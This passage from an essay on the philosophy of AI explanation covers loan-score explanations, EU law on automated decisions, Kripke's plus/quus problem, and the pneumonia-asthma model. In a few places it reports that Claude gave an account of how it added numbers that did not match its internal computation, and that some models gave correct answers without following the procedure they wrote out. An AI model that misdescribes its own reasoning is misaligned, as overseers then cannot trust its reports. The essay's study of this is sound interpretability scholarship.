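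Mittelstadt and colleagues see a use for these simplified models, which they call a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. Someone who has the model and knows where it is accurate can ask what would have happened if the data had been different, and so build a contrastive answer. A trained loan officer could do this for Ana. Their description fits the methods of 2019 better than it fits current work on circuits, which covers internal steps as well as outputs. But the warning also applies to Anthropic's replacement models, which can diverge from the model they approximate.

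### Which asker needs which answer

If the question depends on the asker, it helps to know in advance who asks what. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) tries to work this out, also using the example of a system that assesses loan risk. Zednik takes a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues, and four kinds of question from David Marr's work on explanation in cognitive science: what a system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the system it happens.

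A bank teller who types in applications needs to know what goes into the system and what comes out, for instance that dates of birth start with the year. The employee who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A software engineer who wants to change the system's behaviour needs to know how it gets from input to output, including the variables inside it. An examiner, such as a regulator, has to find out whether the system associates a foreign birthplace with high risk. The applicant wants to know which facts about them affected the decision.

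Answering "why" in Zednik's special sense requires showing that the system's behaviour matches some regularity in its environment, such as a real connection between income and repayment. Making a system transparent to applicants and examiners therefore often means "looking out" at the world rather than "looking inside" the system. This is close to the question of reliability, and it helps explain why an excellent diagnostic can fail to answer either group's question.

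But a person's role gives only a rough idea of their question. Ana asked three different questions as an applicant. Part of the examiner's question does concern the system, namely whether a different birthplace would change the score. An examiner can test this by changing the input, and may also want to look inside the system if other data, such as an address, could stand in for birthplace. Zednik acknowledges that two people in the same role may need different explanations, but sets those differences aside.

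### Explanations that exist whoever asks

Many philosophers disagree that an explanation depends on who is asking. On their view, an explanation is a structure in the world, which people discover as they discover other facts. The heart's pumping explained the circulation of the blood long before anybody asked about it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a view of this kind for neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They start from the fact that trained models often do well on inputs that were not in their training data. A model that can do this has learned regularities in that data, forming an internal structure that uses them to produce its outputs. This structure accounts for the model's behaviour even before any researcher studies it. They call the ideal description of the structure the "ur-explanation".

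Ayonrinde and Jaburi define how well a researcher's account matches the ur-explanation. They call an account explanatorily faithful to a model, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it gives for each layer match the model's activations at that layer. This is stricter than requiring the account to produce the same outputs as the model.

Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 shows why someone might want the stricter test. Claude said it carried the 1, which gives the right answer to every sum, so its description would be a good account if matching outputs were enough. But the steps it described did not match its attribution graph. A person who asked how the model had added and was satisfied with that description would have been wrong. We could not say what their mistake was if an account only had to satisfy its audience.

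This does not refute van Fraassen, who requires the answer to be true. But Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that this requirement is not enough. Van Fraassen places no limits on the relevance relation, so for any two true statements, some relation makes one an answer to a question about the other. They invent a relation of "astral influence", by which the positions of the planets explain the time of a person's death. Both the positions and the death are real, so if someone's relevance relation is astral influence, the theory seems to have to count this as an explanation.

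The usual defence is that the context includes background knowledge, and that accepted science does not recognize astral influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this plausible, but says this account of explanation then offers little help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. A defender can answer that nobody has a better account.

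The loan model shows what the background knowledge has to contain. Suppose somebody says the bank refused Ana because her name comes before Ben's in the alphabet. Her name does come first, and the bank did refuse her, but we reject the explanation because the formula has no term for names, so changing hers would leave the score at 290. That is a fact about what affects what, and it holds regardless of who is asking. So when the question is about causes, van Fraassen's defence relies on the kind of structure his opponents have in mind.

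A similar reply applies to van Fraassen's best-known example, a story about a tower and its shadow. Ordinarily the tower's height explains the shadow's length, but in the story someone designed the tower to cast a shadow of a certain length, so the shadow's length seems to explain the tower's height. Kitcher and Salmon answer that the desire for such a shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself, so the cause still explains the effect. Similarly, a bank's wish to limit its losses may explain why it set the cutoff at 300, but its later losses do not.

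Besold and Uckelman also argue that explanation cannot be a fixed, one-way relation. In set theory, the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's Lemma are equivalent, so either can explain the other, depending partly on which one a person learned first. This is a good objection to the claim that all explanation is one-way, but it does not apply to causal explanation, because a low score cannot cause the earlier missed payment that lowered it.

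### Do the two views conflict?

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two easily confused claims. The first is that people's interests determine what they want explained. This is compatible with every theory of explanation, just as the fact that some physicists study starlight and others study metals is. The second is that whether a given fact explains something still depends on people's interests, even after someone has said exactly what they want explained. Anyone who thinks explanations are structures in the world has to deny the second claim.

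Ana's case mostly supports the weaker claim. Suppose she asks what caused the bank to refuse her loan instead of approving it. Arithmetic settles whether the missed payment made a difference, since her score without it is 330. If she asks why the bank refused her and approved Ben, arithmetic also shows that the missed payment did not make the difference. Her interests determine which question she asks, but not its answer. *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, a reply to van Fraassen, even argues that questions with a contrast and questions about a single statement can be given equivalent readings. On this approach, "Why did the bank refuse Ana and approve Ben?" would be an ordinary request to explain one longer statement.

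Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation of a model depends on the concepts a person starts with and on what the person wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee of safety requires more precision than someone who wants to steer the model roughly in one direction. They also say they want to explain networks themselves, not a network's results for a task such as medical diagnosis. So they are mostly describing what makes an account true of a model, while van Fraassen describes what makes it an answer to somebody's question.

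Researchers still disagree about whether there is exactly one ur-explanation for an account to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. That argument holds that scientific theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network predicted so well without its internal states corresponding to anything in the world. And if a researcher's account correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, and survives interventions, they say it would be a miracle if the account were not close to the ur-explanation.

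The argument gives good reason to think that a successful account describes something real, but much weaker reason to think that only one such account exists. Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that passed the same causal test perfectly in one small network, and that doesn't require an unlikely coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that matching every activation at every layer is a harder test than the one those algorithms passed. But an account that passed this harder test would be almost a copy of the network, and no easier to understand.

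Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the idea that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. In neuroscience, a neuron's firing is one step in a larger mechanism and is itself the result of a smaller one, which involves the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on what the researcher is trying to do. The same may well be true of features and circuits. A model could then have several true explanations at different levels, but each would need evidence at its own level. Even if a reader finds it helpful to think that a model adds numbers by carrying the 1, that explanation still needs evidence that the model performs such a step.

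The two views can also agree about Ana's complaint that the rule is unfair. The causes of the bank's choice are as real as those in the network, but they lie in the bank's records, tests and priorities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit mechanistic interpretability to the model, and warn that this can leave the behaviour of a larger system unexplained. A bank that applies a cutoff to a model's score is a small system of this kind.

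### What a refused customer can demand under EU law

Courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation for the person affected. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. A second court, which had to enforce that decision, was unsure what Dun & Bradstreet had to hand over. According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, this court in Vienna thought the customer should receive, among other things, the data used and the mathematical formula behind the score.

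The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the court held that a company does not meet its duty merely by providing a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the automated decision in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

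According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must instead describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the customer understand the decision and challenge it.

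For Ana, that would mean something like, "We used your income, your time at your address and your missed payments, and with €1,000 more income we would have approved the loan." This explains why the bank refused instead of approving, in a form she can check and dispute. The Court suggested the comparison with different data only as one suitable method, so a company might satisfy the law in another way. In 2019, Zednik thought the GDPR might entitle people to know which factors contributed to a decision, but not how a system calculates the outcome. The Court goes somewhat further and wants people to learn how the company used their data as well, though without the full calculation.

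The Court requires an explanation that the customer can understand and that accurately describes the procedure "actually applied". A clear account of some other procedure would not comply. A legal ruling cannot settle what explanation is, but this one shows that a complete technical account can be insufficient for a practical purpose.

The judgment is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the bank approved Ben, because his income and missed payments are his own personal data. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal other people's protected data or its own trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret. Ana would learn enough to start arguing about whether the rule is fair, but a description of the procedure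 would not justify it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a related right to people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They are entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one like it, so it matters most when a human official makes the decision with a model's help. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems as part of its Digital Omnibus. The right in the Austrian case comes from the GDPR, so that delay would not affect it.

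## Can a full account of the computation say whether the output is right?

If the bank showed Ana every number in its calculation, she would learn how it arrived at 290, but not whether the bank was right to refuse her. Fairness is hard to define, but some philosophers have argued that the same problem arises even when right and wrong are clear, as with true sentences and correct sums. They argue that no amount of detail about a computation can establish whether its output is right.

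Their arguments assume much more knowledge than any interpretability researcher has. If somebody knew every activation in a model and every operation that produced it, with no mislabelled features and no rival circuits left to rule out, would they know whether the output was correct?

### Dennett's two black boxes

In *Two Black Boxes*, the philosopher Dennett (1992) imagines scientists studying two boxes connected by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*. Box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* makes the red light flash, and pressing *b* makes the green light flash. The scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends box B a different string of 10,000 bits.

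Inside box B is an ordinary computer. It performs a few billion operations on each string of bits and ends with a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green one. The scientists can trace every step and understand each individual case. But they cannot work out what the strings that turn on the red light have in common. If they change a bit or two in one of these strings, the amber light almost always flashes instead. They can find out which light a new string will turn on only by running it through the box or working through the program by hand.

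The builders, Al and Bo, then arrive and explain the boxes. Each had spent years filling a database with facts, from baseball statistics to the histories of nations, and had written a program to draw conclusions from them. Pressing button *a* makes box A choose a statement that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code for letters. Box B checks the sentence against its own database. It flashes red if the sentence is true according to that database, green if it is false, and amber if the bits do not form an English sentence. With this explanation, anyone can write a string that makes box B flash red, such as "Whales don't fly".

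As an argument about full accounts of a computation, the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The scientists can explain, step by step, why each string they tried turned on the light it did.
2. They still cannot say what the red strings have in common, or compose new ones.
3. Al and Bo's explanation lets them do both, without correcting or adding a single step.
4. So a complete causal account of every case can leave out what the cases have in common.

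The second premise is the weakest. ASCII gives each letter a fixed pattern of bits, so a scientist who thought to try it could probably have read the messages in an afternoon. But that scientist would have been using knowledge of English, and then of whales, that no record of the operations contains. Dennett's own conclusion is fairly modest. He accepts that some enormously complicated description of the bits alone would pick out exactly the red strings, but thinks it would be useless for stating the pattern compactly or producing new examples. He expects the same difficulty for anyone trying to list the physical properties shared by every sound that a listener hears as an English "r".

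Even Al and Bo's explanation leaves a gap between what box B "believes" and what is true. They first say that the red strings are the true sentences. Philosophers in the story object that some entries in the databases have since been disproven, so red strings are more accurately described as short English sentences that box B counts as true. Suppose the scientists send box B one of the disproven entries. The box flashes red, and a complete trace shows that it did so because Bo had put the sentence in the database. To discover that the sentence is false, the scientists have to look at what it describes.

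About once in a billion trials, button *a* produces a green light or button *b* a red one. Dennett does not explain why, but the databases are only roughly the same, so presumably box A sometimes sends a sentence as true that box B classifies as false. One of the boxes is then wrong. The scientists could trace how each box classified the sentence and find no malfunction in either, but they still would not know which box was wrong.

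### Plus, quus and the machine that answers 5

Dennett's story takes for granted that box B is supposed to be sorting English sentences into true and false. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked what, if anything, makes it the case that a person or a machine is supposed to be doing one thing and not another. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and who now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, called "quus":

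*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, that is true whatever anyone means by "plus". The sceptic asks what makes it a fact that this person was adding all along, since everything they have calculated so far fits both functions. Most of us have added larger numbers, but the problem remains because everyone has some number beyond which they have never added anything.

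Kripke extended the argument to machines in a long footnote and in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out from a transcript. The target was functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which brains and computers could both run. The part about machines goes roughly like this:

1. Every real machine is limited and imperfect. It has a finite memory, its parts jam, and eventually it breaks.
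2. So its behaviour never perfectly matches the function we say it computes, and it is always compatible with other functions too.
3. To say that it computes addition, we therefore have to set aside some of its behaviour, actual or possible, as malfunction.
4. But an output is a malfunction only relative to a program that the machine is supposed to be running.
5. The machine's physical properties determine how it departs from any given program, but not which program it is supposed to be running.
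6. So its physical properties alone do not determine which of its outputs are malfunctions.

The correct output for 68 and 57 is 125 if a machine computes addition and 5 if it computes quaddition, so whether either output is a malfunction depends on which function the machine computes. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the resulting circle. We can discount a machine's breakdowns only if we already know which function it computes, but we have to discount the breakdowns to find that out.

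A reader of *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser, 2012), a blog post about Buechner's chapter, mentions the electrical fuse, which engineers design to burn out. Someone who had never heard of fuses and found a burnt one could study the metal for years without learning whether it had failed or worked as designed.

Whether the output is right also depends on how people read the machine's states. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output voltage is high whenever at least one input is high. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, the circuit computes OR, which is 1 when either input is 1. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, the same circuit computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are. An engineer who needs an AND circuit and reads high as 1 will get the wrong output whenever exactly one input is high, even though the circuit has no fault and its voltages are the same under either reading.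 Burgess mentions this dependence on interpretation but sets it aside to keep the argument simple.

### What inspecting the machine settles

Several readers of Feser's post replied that the puzzle arises only for people who can see only inputs and outputs. They said anyone who understands computers can open the machine and check whether anything in it compares the inputs with 57. This is a good reply to part of the argument, because a wiring diagram does show whether a working machine will answer 125 or 5, even if nobody has ever given it those numbers.

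But being able to predict the output doesn't tell us whether it is right. If the diagram shows a comparison with 57, the machine could be a well-made quadder or an adder with a bug, and an engineer would want to check which one the customer ordered before repairing it.

If a machine computed whatever function it is disposed to compute, it could never be systematically wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses the same proposal for people, with the example of someone who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determined which rule she was following, the rule would be addition without carrying, and 28 would be correct. Counting a model's systematic errors as correct would be a serious problem, since they are the errors a developer most wants to find.

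Defenders of the proposal usually count only what people do under normal conditions. Jared Warren, for instance, excludes situations in which drink or exhaustion interferes with someone's thinking. That accounts for occasional slips. But a language model does not get tired, and it can make systematic errors while working normally, with the same parameters that produce its correct answers.

David Lewis suggested that addition is a more natural function than quaddition, which has an extra "or" in its definition. On this view, some functions match the structure of reality better than others, and when someone's use of a word fits several functions, the word stands for the most natural of them. Even if Lewis is right, the standard comes partly from the structure of reality and not just from the machine. Naturalness can also favour the wrong function. Adding each column and ignoring the carry is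 a fairly simple operation, and it fits every output of a calculator with a broken carry, whereas addition does not. If we chose the most natural function that fits the machine's outputs, we would have to call the broken calculator faultless. Lewis could answer that we should also consider what people built the calculator for, but their purpose is not part of the machine's computation.

### Specifications and training objectives

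People usually say that a machine is supposed to do whatever its designers intended. Burgess suggests that we overlook Kripke's point because we rarely deal with a computer that "just fell from the sky". The manufacturer of a pocket calculator meant it to add, so an output of 5 is a malfunction.

This is the right answer for calculators, but it makes the standard of correctness depend on the manufacturer's intentions. Suppose a factory makes two physically identical machines, one for a customer who ordered an adder and one for a philosopher who ordered a quadder. Both answer 5 to 68 + 57. Only the first customer has grounds for complaint, and comparing the machines would not show which customer that is.

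The factory could store the specification inside the machine, much as developers give a chatbot written instructions. But a stored specification is only more symbols, and the sceptic can ask what those stand for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Kripke's example of someone who claims to add by counting two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. Perhaps by "count" this person has always meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. Any rule for interpreting a rule must itself be interpreted. Engineers can safely ignore this problem because people agree in practice about how to count, but that agreement does not depend on what is stored in the machine.

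A trained model also has a training objective, the measure of error that training reduces. The objective belongs to the training program, and the finished model answers questions without using it. It still seems more promising than a designer's intentions as a standard of correctness, because it is precise and shaped the model's parameters. However, it is applied to only a finite number of examples. If every number in those examples had been below 57, a model that adds and a model that quadds would have received the same score.

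A model can also give a wrong output by meeting its objective. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network called SmartCredit, which programmers train to reproduce the credit scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. If an assessor misjudged one of those customers, SmartCredit does best on the objective by repeating the mistake. The programmers could use the objective to check that the score matches the assessor's, but they would need to know about the customer to tell that it is wrong.

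### Functions that come from selection or learning

Hearts and eyes can malfunction, although on the usual scientific view nobody designed them. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain this by saying that an organ's function is, roughly, what earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still its function, so the gland is malfunctioning.

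Theories of this kind also explain how an internal state can be mistaken. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. On a crude theory, her mental state represents whatever causes it. Small foxes sometimes cause this state, so it must represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan has made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Fred Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In Dretske's sense, a state indicates a cat only if a cat is there. But a state with the function of indicating cats can occur when no cat is there, and then it misrepresents.

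Landau and Keren (2026) apply these ideas to AI models in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. An internal state may correlate with an object, with the background conditions, and with whatever causes errors, so correlation alone cannot determine which of them it represents. The probe results in the triage study are such correlations, so they do not show whether the activations represented emergencies or, say, alarming descriptions. Models did not evolve, but Landau and Keren draw on Nicholas Shea's view that learning and design, like evolution, can give internal states their functions.

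If this is right, trained models have functions and can therefore fail to perform them, but those functions depend on the model's past. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human. This "Swampman" would work as the original does, but on the classical theories his states would have no functions, since nothing selected them. Shea agrees that Swampman's states would represent nothing definite at first, but thinks they would begin to once he had interacted with the world and learned from feedback. On either view, two systems can perform the same computation at a given moment while only one of them is making a mistake.

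Some critics deny that selection can set a standard. Burgess argues that a Darwinian can say that hearts pump blood, but not that they are *for* pumping it. Buechner argues, according to Feser, that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have been just as good for survival. Training has much the same problem, since a training score cannot distinguish between functions that agree on all the training examples. These objections are serious for a theory of the mind, but they matter less here, because selection either provides no standard or provides one that lies in a history rather than in the computation.

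Systemic theories offer another notion of function, one that is internal to the system. They define a part's function as its contribution to what the whole system does, which is close to what researchers mean by the role of a feature in a circuit. To account for malfunction, some supporters of these theories treat it as statistically unusual behaviour. If so, one could find a model's malfunctions by studying only the model, on enough inputs. But in the asthma case, ChatGPT Health usually gave the answer that the study's physicians counted as a mistake, and gave the right one less often.

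### Cappelen and Dever on what an output means

In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie cannot get a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, and lets her watch her data pass through it. None of this answers her question. With different training data, the same initial network could have ended up assessing people's political affiliation or guessing their favourite films.

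The book's main claim is that the content of an AI system's output depends on external facts, such as the system's causal history, and "cannot be found by looking at the internal computational structure of the system". Cappelen and Dever take this view from "externalist" theories of human language, which hold that a name refers to whatever is at the start of the chain of speakers who passed it on, even if the person using the name knows little about that thing.

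They also consider whether we can avoid asking what a stop-sign detector's output means, as long as the detector is reliable. If its light blinks when there are stop signs, we could treat the blinking as evidence of a stop sign, just as we treat smoke as evidence of fire.

Cappelen and Dever reply that the network responds to a very complicated property of the image, which they call S. In the training photographs, S and stop signs mostly occurred together. But a few pieces of coloured tape can leave a stop sign without S, and then the light fails to blink. Engineers call this a misclassification, which assumes that the system is a stop-sign detector. If it is a detector of S, it has made no mistake. Developers of image classifiers do encounter this form of the quus problem. The example is also a good argument that the standard comes from outside the network, since the light's failure to blink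 is an error only because people wanted to detect stop signs.

Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that explaining AI does not require knowledge of its internal structure, because people have always explained and justified their decisions without knowing anything about their neurons. They find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is irrelevant, in which case attempts to explain AI from the inside are bound to fail. That conclusion does not follow. People can justify their decisions without a brain scan, but a scan may still reveal why someone has started to misread words. Cappelen and Dever's own example depends on how S differs from being a stop sign, so researchers who want to know when the detector will fail have good reason to study the network.

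### Kripke's challenge to language models

Barman, Naim and Asher (October 2026) applied the argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. In their version, a model's training data take the place of the sums a person has done so far. They argue that a high score on a finite test does not establish that the model has learned the rule, even if the test includes unusual cases, because any finite set of examples fits more than one rule.

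Barman and colleagues also discuss Kripke's own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein. On this view, no fact about an individual makes 125 the right answer. We say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's often enough, and the community corrects them when they go wrong. Barman and colleagues point out that a model's answers are compared only with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgments. Even where a community's ongoing practice establishes which answers are correct, it does not reveal what ability produces them.

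They therefore propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get harder. They tested ten models with public parameters in this way. One experiment used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, the first problem is about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to replace the numbers with letters and give the formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. It then has to apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure about a laboratory that makes ceramic parts.

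Two of the models did about equally well when they solved the second problem directly. Qwen3-32B got 91.6% correct and the smaller Qwen3-8B got 90.2%. When they had to use their own formulas, their scores were 86.9% and 72.0%, and with much more demanding numbers these fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The formulas were not the main problem. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had found the correct formula, it got 181 right with the original numbers but only 90 with the demanding ones.

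In another experiment, the model received two numbers and a procedure for adding them one digit at a time, carrying where necessary. It had to write out every intermediate state before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B gave the right sum for 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers, but for only 39 of 100 pairs of 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's number of correct sums fell from 82 to zero. Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states.

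That last result is the most useful here because it shows that a correct answer is poor evidence that the model followed the procedure it was given. It resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. But the test compares the answer with what the model wrote, not its activations, so it does not show how the model arrived at the other 66 sums.

The experiments give less support to Kripke's argument. It doesn't predict any particular behaviour, though Barman and colleagues treat the sharp drop in accuracy on longer numbers as what the plus/quus problem predicts. The argument would apply equally to a model that had never made a mistake, since quaddition can always differ from addition at some larger number. The experiments also needed a standard of correctness to find any errors. Barman and colleagues say they use arithmetic and geometry because the right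 answers can be specified independently of the model, and scoring 61 of the 35-digit sums as wrong assumes that the task was addition. The results are also little evidence of what the best models can do, since the models named here date from 2024 and 2025 and are fairly small.

### What the mechanism settles once there is a standard

These arguments don't show that the mechanism is irrelevant to whether an output is right. Burgess allows that "malfunctioning as an implementation of *this* program" may well be a physical property, even though "malfunctioning" on its own is not. So once somebody has chosen the program, an account of the machine can tell us much about whether it implements that program correctly.

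The calculator described earlier adds each column of digits correctly but never carries, so it shows 15 for 68 + 57. An engineer who has found this fault, and who knows that the machine is supposed to add, can work out all its errors without testing any sums. It is right when no column adds up to ten or more, and wrong otherwise. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 55 add up to nine or less. So of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, it gets 55 × 55 = 3,025 right and the other 6,975 wrong. If the machine were supposed to add without carrying, the engineer would conclude from the same inspection that it makes no errors.

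Landau and Keren likewise think that researchers need mechanistic work to find out what a model represents. On Shea's theory, the content of a state depends partly on how later parts of the system use it, and researchers can discover this use only by looking inside the system. On this view, the computation helps determine what counts as a mistake but cannot do so alone.

Published accounts of a model's workings often include a standard for judging the output. When Anthropic's researchers label a feature "sums ending in 5", they describe activations in terms of arithmetic, and a reader can use those labels to check the answer, which the activations alone would not allow. A full account of a computation can therefore seem to establish that the output is right, when the check partly depends on a standard added by the person who labelled it.

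A proof is the best candidate for a computation that establishes its own result. Suppose a program derives a theorem one step at a time, each by a valid rule of logic. Someone who checks every step in the record learns both why the program produced the theorem and why the theorem is true. The record is all the reader needs, given that the rules are valid and the reader knows what the symbols mean, but neither condition follows from the fact that the program ran.

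Medical advice is different, because whether it is right also depends on the patient's condition, which is not part of the computation.

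## Where does the reason for a model's error lie?

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that a person could read. According to one of these rules, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

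Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia was true of the patients in the records. Hospitals usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, they are at much higher risk, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away some of the patients who most needed treatment.

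The rule shows that the model gave these patients a low risk because they had asthma. But the rule was dangerous because of hospital practice, which the researchers learned about from doctors. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the doctors thought the pattern was probably real and that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and so get to hospital sooner.

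### A rule that fits the records but misleads the hospital

A rule can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. It sent everyone with asthma to intensive care, and 50 of them died. It sent the others to an ordinary ward, and 100 of them died. A model trained on these records would learn that the risk of death is 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for the rest. Testing it on patients held back from training would reveal no problem, because their care also depended on whether they had asthma.

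Suppose also that we know something the records do not contain, namely how many of these patients would die at home:

| Deaths per 100 patients | In hospital | At home |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5 | 30 |
| Without asthma | 10 | 12 |

Suppose 100 patients with asthma and 100 without arrive at a hospital that has room for only 100. If it admits those with the higher predicted risk, it takes the patients without asthma, of whom 10 die, and sends home the patients with asthma, of whom 30 die. If it admitted the patients with asthma instead, 5 of them would die, as would 12 of the patients sent home, for a total of 17 deaths rather than 40.

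The model's 5% is the correct death rate for patients with asthma under the usual treatment. But the hospital needs to know how many deaths admission prevents, which is 25 per 100 patients with asthma and 2 per 100 without. Nobody could work this out from the model or the records, because the hospital had never sent these patients home. Collecting the missing data would mean sending them home to see how many died, which, as Caruana (2017) pointed out in a talk, would be unethical.

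Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma term or using medical expertise to change it so that asthma raises the risk. In the example, removing the term would help only partly. The model would then give everyone the same risk, and a hospital that admitted 50 patients of each kind could expect 28.5 deaths. Reducing that to 17 requires someone to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

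Still, the researchers discovered the problem because they could read the rule. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. But the researchers chose logistic regression for use with real patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could easily change that weight. They could have corrected this in the neural network too, but they were worried that it had learned similar patterns they had no way to notice. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

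Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 patients. The model adds up separate terms for single features and pairs of features, and each term can be drawn as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried on the same data. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the terms. The graphs can't show whether this suspicion is correct, because a condition that really protected people would produce the same graph as one that led doctors to treat them sooner.

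Reading a model also exposes an error only if the pattern looks wrong to someone. Suppose intensive care had reduced deaths among patients with asthma only from 30 to 12 per 100. The model would then have rated asthma as slightly more dangerous than no asthma, and a doctor might well have approved the rule. But the model would still have badly understated the benefit of admitting these patients, 18 fewer deaths per 100.

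### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is usually weak evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about. Sullivan calls this "link uncertainty". Many people assume instead that the main obstacle is our failure to understand the network itself.

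Sullivan's first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of counters stand for people of two races. If more than 70% of a counter's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. When the counters stop moving, the board is segregated. Nothing in the model is opaque, but it shows only that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. To explain segregation in a real city, researchers need evidence that people there move for this reason, and that institutional racism, for example, is not the main cause.

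Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Doctors already know a great deal about how the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand which moles need attention and why.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It did unexpectedly badly on one form of diabetes, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did not single anyone out. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that it can suggest hypotheses about diseases but cannot yet explain why a patient develops one.
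- The third network guesses people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs of each person, it could pick out the gay man from a pair of men 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But the network also responded to grooming and to the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with that theory.

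Sullivan concludes that opacity is not what limits our understanding, since the networks are equally opaque but teach us different amounts. The comparison is good evidence that the link matters. It is weaker evidence that opacity doesn't, because it doesn't show whether we would learn more from networks that were less opaque.

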